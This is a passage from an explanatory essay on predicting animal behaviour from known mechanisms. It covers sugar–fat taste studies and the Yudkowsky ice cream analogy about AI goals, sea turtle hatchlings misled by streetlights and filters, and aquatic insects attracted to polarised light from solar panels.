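Unless a₅ is zero, the best amount of sugar changes with the amount of fat, so separate tests of sugar and fat cannot locate the best combination. For people of normal weight, the fitted peak was at 20.7% fat and 7.7% sugar.

Drewnowski, Shrager and colleagues (1989), in *Sugar and Fat*, repeated the test on 25 students, and the peak for liquids closely matched the 1983 result. Three months later, 21 of the students tasted sweetened cottage cheese and cream cheese spread on white bread. The table gives the peaks from both studies.

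| Tasters and food | Best fat level | Best sugar level |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people of normal weight, liquids (1985) | 20.7% | 7.7% |
| 12 obese people, liquids (1985) | 34.4% | 4.4% |
| 8 formerly obese people, liquids (1985) | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| 25 students, liquids (1989) | 20.1% | 13.0% |
| 21 students, solids (1989) | 35.1% | 16.6% |

The decimal places suggest more precision than the tests support. No liquid sample had between about 12% and 37% fat, so the result at 20% was interpolated from the fitted surface. Of the liquids they tasted in 1989, students rated half-and-half (12% fat) with 5–10% sugar highest, whereas the 1983 favourite had three times as much fat. Leohr and Kjellsson (2020), in *Sweet/Fat Preference Taste in Subjects Who are Lean, Obese and Very Obese*, found that pleasantness increased with sugar and fat but dropped in mixtures with 37.5% fat. There is good evidence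 that preference peaks at some intermediate mixture, but in liquids the peak could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 37% fat.

Even an accurate peak for one food may not apply to another. The sugar level a student liked best in liquids moderately predicted the level that student liked best in solids (a correlation of 0.43). For fat, the correlation was almost zero (0.02), and 12 of the 21 students preferred more fat in solids than in liquids. The students were also worse at judging the fat content of solids. Drewnowski and colleagues suggest that people detect fat mainly through texture, which a solid can disguise.

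Monkeys also like fat and sugar together. *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans* (2025) describes three macaques that chose among milkshakes with matched flavour and temperature. They chose the high-fat, high-sugar version most often and generally cared more about sugar than fat. The experiment used only two levels of each nutrient, so it could not show whether their liking would decline at higher levels.

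### The ice cream argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has long used ice cream as an example of how hard preferences are to predict. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that nothing in our ancestors' environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this was plainly untrue, because our ancestors had both honey and animal fat.

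The critic compared ice cream with a mixture of honey and animal fat. Ice cream is about 20% sugar, 10% fat and 0.08% salt. Honey is 82% sugar, and animal fat is close to pure fat, with about 0.15% salt. A mixture of 30% honey and 70% animal fat therefore has about 25% sugar, 70% fat and 0.1% salt, which is more of all three than ice cream has. The critic agreed that people want ice cream more than this mixture but did not know why.

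Yudkowsky conceded the point and restated the argument. Ice cream resembles things that were scarce and valuable to our ancestors, but its appeal also depends on details with no obvious connection to the ancestral diet, such as being cold rather than melted. He wrote that what most excites human taste buds seems "almost impossible to have called in advance by any simple means".

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then made the critic's counterexample part of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine aliens who know that natural selection shaped human taste to seek energy-rich food and salt. The aliens predict that future humans will enjoy raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but fail to predict ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to argue that people could know how an AI was trained and still not know what it would want.

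The aliens know what selection rewarded, but nothing about receptors, gut signals or how liking changes as a mixture gets richer. They could have made a better guess with the 1989 taste tests. An equal mixture of honey and fat has more than twice as much sugar as the sweetest sample in those tests, and liking had usually begun to fall well before that. The best solid mixture, with 35% fat and 17% sugar, would need about 35 parts fat, 20 parts honey and 45 parts of something else, such as the water and protein in cream or soft cheese. The aliens could get from there to sweetened dairy food, though not to freezing it, but they would be starting from experiments in which people tasted sweetened dairy food.

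The critic noted that melted ice cream and warm cola taste too sweet, and guessed that cold weakens the taste enough to get past a natural dislike of extreme sweetness while the body still receives the sugar. Another commenter suggested that cold draws attention away from the sweetness. Both ideas are testable, but neither came with an experiment, and the dairy studies cannot be used to choose between them because every sample was served chilled.

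### Tasting the aliens' prediction

In November 2025 the blogger aggliu tried the alien recipe and described the result in *I ate bear fat, to prove a point*. The tasting took place at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers, and used rendered bear fat instead of raw fat to avoid parasites. Guests could eat it with honey and salt flakes on bread or crackers. About ten people came, and six filled in a survey with ratings out of 10 for the snack and ice cream.

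Three of the six rated ice cream higher, two rated the snack higher and one gave both a 10. Nobody gave the snack less than 7. The average rating was 8.5 for each food.

These numbers are too weak to show that the two are equally good. aggliu points out that the respondents chose to try bear fat and stayed long enough to complete the survey. They may have enjoyed the novelty, and they compared a snack in front of them with a memory of ice cream. The snack also had expensive honey and salt, while the remembered ice cream may have been ordinary. Most of these flaws favour the snack. A fairer test would give strangers small portions of both, without telling them the story behind the food, and repeat the comparison over several weeks.

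Even so, the ratings are evidence against the idea that the aliens' snack would be unpleasant. Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, a reader of the post, did not think Yudkowsky had meant that. On that reading, the aliens would be wrong only if they expected honeyed bear fat to become a major treat. Yudkowsky himself responded that the snack is not popular in supermarkets, and asked why nobody was betting on its commercial success if a third of tasters preferred it to ice cream.

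### What people like and what producers sell

Several people who replied to the tasting gave reasons other than taste for why shops don't sell bear fat. Bears are dangerous, breed slowly and do not live in herds. Feeding a carnivore on plant-eating animals also wastes most of the energy in the plants, so farmers do better with grazing animals. aggliu doubted that anyone could get enough autumn bear fat to supply even a food truck.

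But a shortage of bears does not explain why honeyed lard is rare, since pigs are easy to farm and lard is cheap. People do eat similar foods. One commenter's father-in-law had enjoyed a sandwich of lard, honey and chestnuts in the Alps. Most food start-ups fail, but aggliu thought that one selling honeyed beef tallow might have better odds than average. Ice cream is still far more common than any of these foods.

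Digestion may explain some of the remaining difference. One commenter argued that a bowl of pure rendered fat would make most people feel sick, whereas the fat in cream is easier to digest because it is already dispersed in water as small droplets. If so, honeyed fat could be delicious in a few bites but revolting by the bowl. This fits the tasting, where people ate small amounts on crackers. But the evidence is anecdotal, and another commenter reported sipping 150 millilitres of olive oil over 45 minutes without much trouble.

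These explanations are reasonable, but the people who proposed them already knew that people prefer ice cream. One participant asked whether the same reasoning could predict some feature of the evolved world that the reasoner did not already know. The commenter who had proposed the digestion explanation replied that it came from eating pure fat and noticing the effects, and that aliens who cared about the answer would run experiments on people too. The commenter made a good case for experiments, but in doing so conceded that knowing what selection favoured is not enough to make such predictions.

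More precise predictions are also harder to make. Milkshakes, frozen yogurt and sweetened cream are all popular, so an observer who predicted "something sweet made with milk fat" would have been right about a large family of foods. That prediction would be fairly easy for an observer who knew which animals people could farm. Predicting that ice cream in particular would fill supermarket freezers would also require knowledge of refrigeration, prices and local habits, which can't be learned by studying the tongue or gut.

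Whether the aliens in the ice cream argument were right therefore depends on what they were trying to predict. If they were predicting that people would enjoy honeyed bear fat at first taste, the limited evidence suggests they were right. Nobody has tested whether people would prefer it to ice cream after eating both for months, and the known gut signals do not settle this because both foods contain sugar and fat. If the aliens were predicting what people would manufacture, they were wrong, and a complete account of human taste would not have been enough to correct them.

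## How turtle hatchlings find the sea and why streetlights mislead them

A sea turtle hatchling digs its way out of the sand, usually at night, and almost immediately crawls toward water it has never seen. Biologists call this seafinding, and it ought to be one of the easier responses to predict. The first crawl doesn't depend on learning, whereas what people eat depends on learning, prices and refrigeration as well as taste. Biologists have also studied seafinding for more than a century, using blindfolds, goggles and lamps of many colours.

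A broad prediction from the mechanism is that a lamp behind a nesting beach will draw hatchlings inland, and this has held up well. A more specific prediction is that loggerhead turtles will ignore such a lamp if a filter removes its shorter wavelengths. A Florida electricity company modified hundreds of streetlights based on this prediction, but filtered lamps still attracted hatchlings when researchers tested them.

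### How hatchlings choose a direction

According to the newspaper article *How Turtles Find the Sea*, George Parker, a Harvard zoologist who published on the subject in 1922, believed that hatchlings tend to go downhill and toward a clear, open horizon. The second idea has held up better. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches*, a manual from Florida's wildlife agency, Witherington, Martin and Trindell (2014) conclude that slope has little influence when hatchlings can see. With both eyes covered, hatchlings circle or stay where they are.

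In 1968 Nicholas Mrosovsky and Sara Shettleworth covered one eye of some green turtle hatchlings, which then circled toward the uncovered eye. This result, reported in *Wavelength Preferences and Brightness Cues in the Water Finding Behaviour of Sea Turtles*, fits a simple account in which a hatchling turns toward the side that receives more light and goes straight when both sides receive the same amount. With one eye covered, the light is always uneven, so the hatchling keeps turning. Movement directed toward or away from light is called *phototaxis*.

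On another account, an array of light sensors in the eyes picks out the brightest direction at once. Witherington and colleagues think the existing experiments cannot distinguish between the two accounts. The hatchling heads for the brightest direction either way, so the difference hardly matters for predicting where it will go.

A hatchling's direction depends much more on which parts of the scene it uses. Experimenters have built artificial scenes in which the brightest direction differs between a wide view and a narrow one. Hatchlings went towards the direction that was brightest in the wide view, which suggests that they combine light from about 180° of the horizon. Vertically, they use only a thin band. For loggerheads it runs from about 10° below the horizon to 30° above it, and for green turtles and olive ridleys it covers just a few degrees. A streetlight on a 10-metre pole 60 metres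 away is about 9° above the horizon, well within the loggerhead's band, while a high moon is above it.

Hatchlings also respond to shapes. Mrosovsky and Shettleworth placed large obstructions on a beach and found that hatchlings headed for the middle of the open horizon. In 1992 Michael Salmon and colleagues showed that hatchlings crawl away from tall, dark silhouettes, such as a vegetated dune, and toward a lower, flatter horizon.

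On a natural beach the sea is usually both the lower and the brighter side, so it is hard to tell which cue matters more. *Orientation and open sea navigation in sea turtles*, a 1996 review, suggests that hatchlings look first for the lowest illuminated horizon and perhaps use brightness only when the horizon is equally high in every direction. The pond prey presented the same problem, because their two danger cues always occurred together until something new arrived.

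### When brightness and shape disagree

Blair Witherington separated the effects of shape and brightness in the laboratory by putting black and white stripes on one side of a hatchling and a uniformly lit surface on the other. When the striped side was twice as bright as the plain side, hatchlings still tended to crawl away from the stripes. At three times the brightness they had no common direction, and at five times most of them crawled toward the stripes. Shape can therefore outweigh a modest difference in brightness but not a large one.

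Two experiments with wax paper, which lets light through but blurs shapes, show when hatchlings need to see shapes to find the sea. In 1985 Mrosovsky and Kingsmill fitted loggerhead hatchlings with wax-paper goggles, and the hatchlings still went to the sea. Witherington later tested hatchlings on an east-facing beach while the moon was setting over the land. Those in clear cylinders headed for the sea, but those in cylinders covered with wax paper headed roughly toward the moon. Brightness alone is enough to guide hatchlings on most nights, but they also need to see shapes when the moon is low over the land.

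A lamp misleads hatchlings more than the moon does because it lights so little of their surroundings. Witherington (2022) explains in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?* that moonlight spreads through the atmosphere and brightens every direction, so the moon is only one part of a bright scene. A nearby lamp looks bright because it is close, but it is too weak to light the sky or the water, so the hatchling sees one very bright direction and darkness everywhere else. This explains why reports of hatchlings going astray in Florida are most common around the new moon, when there is the least natural light to offset the lamps.

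### Whether anyone predicted the effect of lamps

The earliest report of lamps disrupting seafinding that Witherington and colleagues cite is Daniel and Smith's, from 1947. By 1963 McFarlane had described hatchlings crushed on a road. No one seems to have published a prediction before 1947 that lamps would attract hatchlings.

The first observations of hatchlings crawling to lamps were *unforeseeable* from the mechanism as biologists then understood it. Hooker (1907–1911) and Parker (1922) had shown that hatchlings use sight and that screens interfere with their crawl. Hooker suggested that the blue of the ocean attracted them, and Parker emphasised the open horizon. A turtle that sought blue water or an open horizon might well ignore a white lamp above a dark dune. People already knew that moths gather at lamps, but that analogy gave no information about how turtles steer.

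Much of the evidence that hatchlings seek brightness comes from experiments in which they crawled toward artificial light, so their attraction to lamps in general can't also count as a successful prediction from the brightness rule. Only correct predictions about beaches and lamps that nobody had yet studied can count.

It has worked well in those cases. Witherington and colleagues advise that any artificial light visible to a person standing on a beach is likely to cause problems for the turtles that nest there, so we can foresee the response to new lamps on land.

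It was less certain that lamps would mislead hatchlings in the sea. Laboratory work suggested that hatchlings rely more on waves and the Earth's magnetic field once they are swimming, although some also swam toward lamps. In *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, Thums, Whiting and colleagues (2016) glued tiny transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings in Western Australia. Half of them entered the water with a 400-watt lamp shining from a moored boat. With the lamp on, 88% of the tracks led toward it, and hatchlings stayed 23% longer in the tracking area, where fish could eat them.

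Lamps mislead adult turtles less often than they mislead hatchlings. When Witherington lit stretches of nesting beach, only four green turtles and one loggerhead lost their way back to the sea. Witherington and colleagues call the rarity of such cases surprising. Experiments with blindfolds suggest that adults also steer by balancing the light between their eyes, so an observer who knew only this might expect lamps to mislead them about as often as hatchlings. Knowing how an animal steers toward light is evidently not enough to predict how strongly it will respond at every age.

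### The filtered streetlights

The colour of light depends on its wavelength, which runs from about 400 nanometres for violet to about 700 for red. In the early 1990s Witherington, partly with Karen Bjorndal, offered hatchlings a choice between a dark window and one lit by a single wavelength. Green turtles, olive ridleys and hawksbills approached light from 350 to 600 nanometres. Loggerheads approached light from 350 to 500 nanometres but were indifferent to, or crawled away from, light from 530 to 700.

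Another result suggested that this was a response to colour. When Witherington added bright yellow light to a lamp that attracted loggerheads, the lamp attracted them less, even though it was brighter. An animal that simply sought the brightest direction would have been more attracted to it.

These findings suggested that filtering streetlights might protect hatchlings. The usual streetlight in Florida was a high-pressure sodium lamp, which emits wavelengths on both sides of 530 nanometres. Filtering out the shorter ones would leave only light that loggerheads had ignored or avoided. According to *Filtered Streetlights Attract Hatchling Marine Turtles* (2006), the Florida Power and Light Company therefore put orange acrylic filters in hundreds of streetlights along the coast of South Florida. General Electric, which made filters of this kind, promoted them as a simple way to make harmful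 lights "turtle friendly".

In the first field tests, an amber filter worked well for adult loggerheads coming ashore to nest. The tests with hatchlings were inconclusive because the glow from nearby towns varied from night to night, and researchers could not separate its effect from that of the filtered lamps. The 2006 experiments therefore took place in dark rooms.

The first experiment used a circular platform with 60 pockets around its edge to catch the hatchlings. A sodium lamp, dimmed to match a streetlight seen from a nest, shone from one side. Thirty loggerheads and thirty green turtles took part in each of four conditions: darkness, the plain lamp, the lamp behind an amber filter that removed wavelengths below 530 nanometres, and the lamp behind a red filter that removed those below 570. In darkness, neither species crawled in a common direction. In all three lit conditions, both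 species strongly tended to crawl toward the lamp.

The second experiment used only loggerheads, which crawled along a runway and had to turn left or right at the end. In the simplest trials, a lamp shone from only one side. It matched an unfiltered 70-watt streetlight at either 40 or 60 metres, and each test used 25 hatchlings.

| Lamp | Wavelengths removed | Brighter setting (40 m) | Dimmer setting (60 m) |
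|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered sodium | none | significant attraction | 96% turned toward it |
| Amber filter | below 530 nm | no significant attraction | 76% turned toward it |
| Red filter | below 570 nm | no significant attraction | 84% turned toward it |

At the dimmer setting, both filtered lamps attracted hatchlings, contrary to the prediction. The red lamp attracted two more than the amber one, even though it let through less of the shorter-wavelength light, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

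The results at the brighter setting are only weak evidence that the filters partly worked. With 25 hatchlings, at least 18 had to turn the same way for a significant result. If a filtered lamp really drew 65% of hatchlings, a test of this size would miss the effect about seven times in ten.

Other trials gave hatchlings a choice between an amber-filtered lamp and an unfiltered one. They preferred the unfiltered lamp when both were at full strength. They had no clear preference when the experimenters dimmed the unfiltered lamp 100-fold, and they favoured the filtered lamp when the unfiltered one was dimmed 1,000-fold. The filters therefore made the lamp much less attractive, which would matter most where a competing cue, such as a tall dune, was strong enough to overcome the remaining attraction.

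### Why the filters failed

The 2006 paper proposes that loggerheads avoid long wavelengths only in fairly bright light. Turtles, like people, have cones, which distinguish colours but need plenty of light, and rods, which work in dim light but cannot tell colours apart. In earlier experiments, Witherington had found that faint light attracted loggerheads at every wavelength tested, including those they avoided when the light was brighter. A hatchling that sees only with its rods would treat a faint orange lamp like any other faint light.

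A hatchling's own movement could make this worse. Light from a lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so at 60 metres it is about (40/60)² = 0.44 times as strong as at 40 metres. A filtered lamp might have no effect on a hatchling at its nest but start to attract it as it crawled away toward the sea. The 2006 paper therefore recommends testing hatchlings across the whole range of brightness they meet on the way to the water.

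The low-light attraction is well supported, but the experiment does not show that hatchlings switch from one response to the other between 40 and 60 metres. In people, the change from rod to cone vision is gradual and covers roughly a 3,000-fold range of brightness, according to Witherington and colleagues' figures. If turtles are similar, a twofold change in brightness should make only a small difference. The filtered lamps may also have been somewhat attractive at the brighter setting, so the true difference in attraction between the two settings could be much smaller than it appears.

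More recent work supports the idea that colour matters little on dark nights, at least for leatherbacks. *Experimental Analysis of Wavelength Preferences Shown by Hatchling Leatherback Sea Turtles* (2022) reports an experiment that gave hatchlings a choice between near-ultraviolet light at 380 nanometres and visible light at 500. The experimenters first found the faintest light of each wavelength that attracted hatchlings, then raised both by the same proportion. If hatchlings preferred the shorter wavelength for its colour, they should still have chosen it. The 41 hatchlings showed no significant preference, so they were probably responding to how bright each light looked to them.

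This result also casts doubt on an inference from the 1960s. Mrosovsky and Shettleworth had found that green turtle hatchlings preferred blue light to red until the red was about 630 times stronger. Electrical recordings from the retina suggested that a 100-fold difference should have made the two colours equally bright. Mrosovsky and Shettleworth took the remaining sixfold difference as a sign that hatchlings also cared about colour. But this inference holds only if the retina's electrical response matches the brightness on which the hatchling acts, and later measurements showed that it does not. Leatherback hatchlings are attracted at the lowest intensity by some of the shortest wavelengths, while their retina's electrical response is most sensitive to some of the longest.

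*Colour vision of green turtle (Chelonia mydas) hatchlings* reports four types of cone in green turtles, one of which absorbs most strongly at 560–565 nanometres, in the green-yellow range. Green turtles see yellow light well, yet it attracts them only weakly. An observer who knew only the sensor, even in some detail, could therefore wrongly predict a strong attraction, because later steps in the chain from object to action give the sensor's output a different weight.

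For the filters, the missing knowledge was already available. By 1977 researchers had described rods and cones in turtle retinas, and it was well known that animals with both often lose colour vision in dim light. Witherington's 1992 dissertation provided the evidence that loggerheads avoid yellow light, but it also reported that faint light of any colour attracts them.

Witherington and Bjorndal (1991), in *Influences of artificial lighting on the seaward orientation of hatchling loggerhead turtles*, released loggerhead hatchlings in a sand arena with a lamp at right angles to the direction of the sea. They tested five types of lamp, each at high and low intensity. Four of them, including a red-tinted bulb, shifted the hatchlings' direction at both intensities. The fifth, a yellow-tinted bulb, shifted it only at low intensity.

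The filters' designers therefore mispredicted how loggerheads would respond to filtered streetlights, even though published work pointed to the right answer. They expected the filters to eliminate the lamps' attraction for hatchlings, but the filters only reduced it. Their prediction applied an accurate description of behaviour in bright light to dim light. Anyone who had also considered how the retina works would have had good reason to doubt it.

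### Amber and red LEDs

The same expectation carried over to light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which can produce a narrow range of wavelengths without a filter. Robertson, Booth and Limpus (2016), in *An assessment of ‘turtle-friendly’ lights on the sea-finding behaviour of loggerhead turtle*, tested commercial amber and red LEDs on hatchlings from Queensland, Australia. The amber light was strongest at 620 nanometres and the red at 640, both well inside the range that Florida loggerheads had ignored or avoided.

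"Contrary to expectations", the amber lights disrupted seafinding, especially when there was no moon. The red lights were less disruptive but still misdirected hatchlings within 4 metres. Several lights had a greater effect than one. The red lights were dimmer than the amber ones, so the comparison does not show that red is the safer colour.

By 2016 there were two reasons to doubt that these lights would be harmless. The filtered-streetlight results had been published ten years earlier. In 2012 Fritsches reported that Australian loggerheads, unlike those in Florida, do not avoid yellow light, so a prediction based on one population may fail for another of the same species. Marangoni, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems*, conclude that the wavelengths and intensities that cause harm probably vary within and between species, and they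 call for research at individual sites.

Researchers believed green turtles could not see the light from oil-production flares on Thevenard Island, off north-western Australia. Hatchlings near the flares still lost their way on moonless nights, although the effect weakened with distance and as the moon grew fuller. Either the turtles could see more of the light than researchers expected, or the flares affected them in some other way.

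### Keeping light off the beach

Lamps still lead many hatchlings astray. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) covers a heavily developed stretch of Florida's west coast from 2018 to 2023. Of 1,048 loggerhead nests from which hatchlings emerged, 377 (36%) had at least five hatchlings whose tracks led the wrong way. On average, about half the hatchlings in an affected nest went astray. Only 39% of these stray hatchlings reached the water, and 6% ended up on roads or in parking lots.

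The yearly share of affected nests ranged from 26% in 2018 to 50% in 2023. The survey did not include the central part of the county in 2018 and 2019, so those years are not directly comparable with later ones.

Some of the patterns fit the seafinding rule. Hatchlings went astray more often on nights with less moonlight. Nests on the upper beach were affected less often than those in the middle, with yearly averages of 29% and 49%. Hatchlings that emerge close to a dune or wall may see a taller dark shape behind them, which may also hide some of the lamps. McNally and colleagues did not measure the light at each nest, so this is only one possible explanation.

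Florida still recommends lamps with wavelengths of 560 nanometres or more, but also asks that they be low, shielded and aimed downward. McNally and colleagues report that few residents and businesses have adopted such lighting. Witherington and colleagues treat long wavelengths as a further precaution for light that still reaches the beach after people have switched off, dimmed or shielded what they can.

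Hatchlings' behaviour is much easier to predict when no artificial light reaches the beach. They then face roughly the conditions in which their rule evolved, so the prediction doesn't require knowing how they respond to each wavelength at each level of brightness. Between 2010 and 2012, owners of 65 large beachfront properties in Florida replaced their problem lights, darkening about 14 kilometres of beach. Reports of hatchlings going astray there fell significantly in 2011 and stayed low the following year.

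In 2001, engineers set small LEDs into a coastal road in Boca Raton, and the city switched off the tall streetlights during the nesting season. Nobody reported a hatchling going astray on the adjacent beach the following year. In field tests, neither people nor instruments could detect the LEDs from the beach. Loggerhead hatchlings crawled to the sea whether the LEDs were on or off, but they scattered when the streetlights came back on.

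## Reflection as a sign of water: insects at solar panels and bats at smooth surfaces

A turtle hatchling's response to a lamp depends on colour, brightness and nearby shapes, but the designers of the failed streetlight filters considered only colour. Many flying insects that breed in water rely much more heavily on a single cue, the horizontal polarisation of reflected light. A camera with the right filter can measure this polarisation on almost any surface, so researchers can check whether a new object resembles water before an insect meets it. Solar panels and their coatings are therefore unusually good tests of prediction from a mechanism, although the prediction for one coating was clearly wrong.

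### How water polarises light

Light is a wave whose electric field vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. In direct sunlight, the field vibrates in all of these directions at random. Light is polarised when one direction dominates, and the degree of polarisation is the share of the light that vibrates in that direction. Polarised sunglasses cut the glare from a lake because they block horizontal vibrations.

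When sunlight strikes a pond, part of it reflects and the rest bends down into the water. The incoming light makes electric charges in the water vibrate, and these charges send out the reflected light. But a vibrating charge sends no light along the line of its vibration. At one angle of incoming light, the reflected ray is perpendicular to the bent ray, so charges that vibrate in the vertical plane of the rays vibrate along the direction of the reflected ray. They add no light to it, so the reflected light vibrates only horizontally.

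That angle follows from Snell's law, sin θ = n sin r. Here θ is the angle of the incoming ray from the vertical, r is the angle of the bent ray, and n is the refractive index, which measures how strongly a material bends light. If the two outgoing rays are perpendicular, r = 90° − θ, so sin r = cos θ and tan θ = n. The result is Brewster's angle:

θ = arctan(n)

Water has a refractive index of about 1.33, so the light it reflects is most strongly polarised at an angle of incidence of 53.1°. *Polarized Light Pollution of Fixed-Tilt Photovoltaic Solar Panels Measured by Drone-Polarimetry* (Takács, Száz and colleagues, 2024) calculates an angle of 56.3° for the glass cover of a solar panel, which has a refractive index of about 1.5. Polarisation weakens gradually on either side of the peak, so a difference of three degrees is unlikely to help an insect tell glass from water.

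Ponds and lakes polarise light less completely than some artificial surfaces do, because some of the light enters the water, scatters off mud or sand and comes back out, diluting the reflection. *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* (Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues, 2026) reports polarisation of roughly 30–80% for natural water and up to 95–100% for some artificial surfaces. The strongest polarisers are smooth and dark, since dark materials absorb the light that would otherwise dilute the reflection.

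Diehl, Robertson and Kosciuch (2024), in *Investigating the “Lake Effect” Influence on Avian Behavior*, measured degrees of polarisation of up to 83% in visible light from solar panels. Boda, Horváth and colleagues (2014), in *Phototaxis and polarotaxis hand in hand*, measured about 52% for shiny black plastic and 16% for matte black canvas under an overcast sky. Asphalt varies in how strongly it polarises light. Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016), in *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, list it among surfaces that can polarise light more strongly than water, but the road in their experiment polarised light weakly compared with their test panels.

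### The insects' rule

In its simplest form, the rule has two conditions. An insect treats a surface as water if

d > d* and |α − 90°| < α*

where d is the degree of polarisation and α is its angle from the vertical. The thresholds d* and α* vary between species. Száz and colleagues use 15% and 10° for horseflies and mayflies. An insect that detects such light flies down to it, and a female may lay her eggs there. On a dry surface, the eggs dry out and die.

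*Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 300 species of aquatic insect are attracted to horizontally polarised light. Some artificial surfaces polarise light more strongly than water, and many insects prefer to lay eggs on these surfaces even when suitable water is nearby.

Researchers worked out the rule mainly by setting out surfaces and counting the insects that came. When they began using it to make predictions, they still knew little about how the insects sense polarisation. In 2016, Száz and colleagues noted that nobody knew which wavelengths horseflies, mayflies and midges use to perceive it. This matters little for shiny black surfaces, because they polarise all visible colours about equally.

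### Which attractions came as a surprise

By 1991 Rudolf Schwind had shown that many water insects find water by the polarisation of the light it reflects. Other researchers then used this to explain why insects were trapped in Kuwait's oil lakes (reported in 1996), why mayflies laid eggs on asphalt roads (1998), and why male dragonflies defended territories over car bonnets (2005) and black gravestones (2007). Once Schwind's finding was published, anyone could have predicted these attractions by measuring the polarisation of light reflected from a road or a gravestone, but in these cases people noticed the insects first and explained their behaviour afterwards.

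Black plastic sheeting is harder to classify because farmers spread it on fields, where it traps insects, but researchers also lay it out as a test surface. Boda and colleagues used it to test an idea prompted by a chance observation near Lake Balaton in Hungary, where large water beetles had landed on a lamplit asphalt road but not on the lamplit soil beside it. The team suspected that lamps attract insects from a distance and polarised reflections then keep them there, so the two together would do more harm than either alone.

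On five nights in 2011, researchers placed four sheets, each 2 metres square, near a marsh and counted the water beetles and bugs that landed.

| Surface | Lamp | Beetles and bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Matte black canvas | off | 13 |
| Matte black canvas | on | 7,922 |
| Shiny black plastic | off | 8,510 |
| Shiny black plastic | on | 29,682 |

The lamplit plastic caught 1.8 times as many insects as the lamplit canvas and the unlit plastic combined. The team had correctly predicted that the combination would be worse, but could not have calculated how much worse from the separate rules for lamps and polarisation.

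Researchers reasoned that solar panels, being smooth and dark, should attract insects that look for water. In 2010 Gábor Horváth, Bruce Robertson and colleagues found that panels polarise light almost completely at Brewster's angle, and that mayflies, horseflies and long-legged flies were strongly attracted to them in field tests. The measurements and tests appeared in the same paper, so there is no separately dated forecast to check. The attraction was still predicted, in a looser sense, because the reasoning did not depend on first seeing insects at panels.

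### Why white lines keep insects away

As a remedy, the same team broke up the panels' polarised reflection with white lines. Panels with white borders and grids were 10 to 26 times less attractive than panels without them. *Solar panels can attract breeding water insects* (2010), a Michigan State University release, presents this as a useful case of habitat fragmentation, in which animals avoid a habitat that comes in small pieces. The team estimated that the lines would reduce a panel's energy output by about 1.8%. Enviweb points out that the experiments measured attraction, not the effect on reproduction.

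The remedy worked, but the explanation may have been wrong, because white lines reduce the total area that polarises light as well as dividing the panel into pieces. Forgan and colleagues separated the two effects using black, oil-filled trays beside the Shenandoah River in Virginia. White lines covered 0%, 2.2%, 6.5% or 11% of each tray. At each coverage above 0%, one pattern cut the black area into separate pieces and another left it connected.

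White lines on 2.2% of the surface reduced the catch of long-legged flies by 57.6%, and cutting the black area into pieces made no significant difference. Forgan and colleagues conclude that these flies judge a surface by the overall proportion that polarises light. This is plausible. Losing 2.2% of the polarising area seems too little to halve the catch, but white paint reflects much more light than black, so it dilutes the average polarisation by more than its share of the area. However, the catch did not differ significantly between trays with 2.2%, 6.5% and 11% white, so the flies may instead avoid any surface with white lines.

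Other aquatic flies responded less consistently. Dividing the black area reduced their numbers at 2.2% white but increased them at 6.5%. The trays caught too few mayflies to test. An engineer who doesn't know why white lines work can therefore still predict that they will help, but would have trouble choosing the best pattern for a given site.

### Coatings that should have worked

Anti-reflective coatings let solar panels capture more light. Száz and colleagues expected the coatings to also reduce polarised reflection, and predicted that horseflies, mayflies and midges would find coated panels less attractive. To test this, they covered black card with either ordinary glass or porous anti-reflective glass, making a shiny surface and a matte one that were otherwise alike.

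On 11 sunny days at a Hungarian horse farm, two observers recorded every horsefly that circled, touched or landed on the surfaces, and swapped the surfaces every half hour. As predicted, the shiny surface drew more horseflies than the matte one, with 3.4 times as many circling and 5.2 times as many landing for at least three seconds. In sunshine, the shiny surface reflected horizontally polarised light in all four viewing directions the team measured, while the matte one did so only when viewed towards or directly away from the sun.

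The team tested mayflies and midges on a road beside a mountain creek, photographing the matte and shiny surfaces on eight evenings. Midges visited both surfaces about equally, but the matte one attracted four times as many mayflies as the shiny one. The surfaces lay in the shade of trees, where the light is like that under an overcast sky. In such light, both surfaces reflect horizontally polarised light in every direction, and the matte one polarises it slightly less. Under the rule, mayflies should therefore have preferred the shiny surface only slightly or not at all. The evidence that they preferred the matte one is fairly weak (p = 0.04), and some of the 367 mayflies in the photographs may have been counted more than once.

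Száz and colleagues suggest that the mayflies were looking for calm water. Ripples make the angle of polarisation vary across a pond, so a more uniform angle could be a sign of still water, where some mayfly larvae develop best. The angle varied less across the matte surface, but only by about half a degree. Száz and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and testing it would require surfaces that differ only in how much the angle varies.

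In 2014 Miklós Blahó and colleagues, including several members of the team, had reported that the same mayfly species preferred matte dark grey cars to shiny black ones. The mayfly experiment took place the following May. As with the streetlight filters, researchers mispredicted a response even though published work already suggested the opposite.

A later coating did much better. Fritz, Horváth and colleagues (2020), in *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, copied the microscopic cones on rose petals into a clear plastic. They expected its very rough surface to scatter light and attract few insects. Their controls were smooth black plastic and the petal texture covered with a sheet of glass, which made the outer surface smooth again.

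| Coating | Insects | Visits to smooth surface ÷ visits to coated surface |
|---|---|---|
| Porous glass (2016) | horseflies | 3.4–5.6 |
| Porous glass (2016) | mayflies | 0.25 |
| Porous glass (2016) | midges | about 1 |
| Rose-petal texture (2020) | horseflies | about 12 |
| Rose-petal texture (2020) | mayflies | about 25 |

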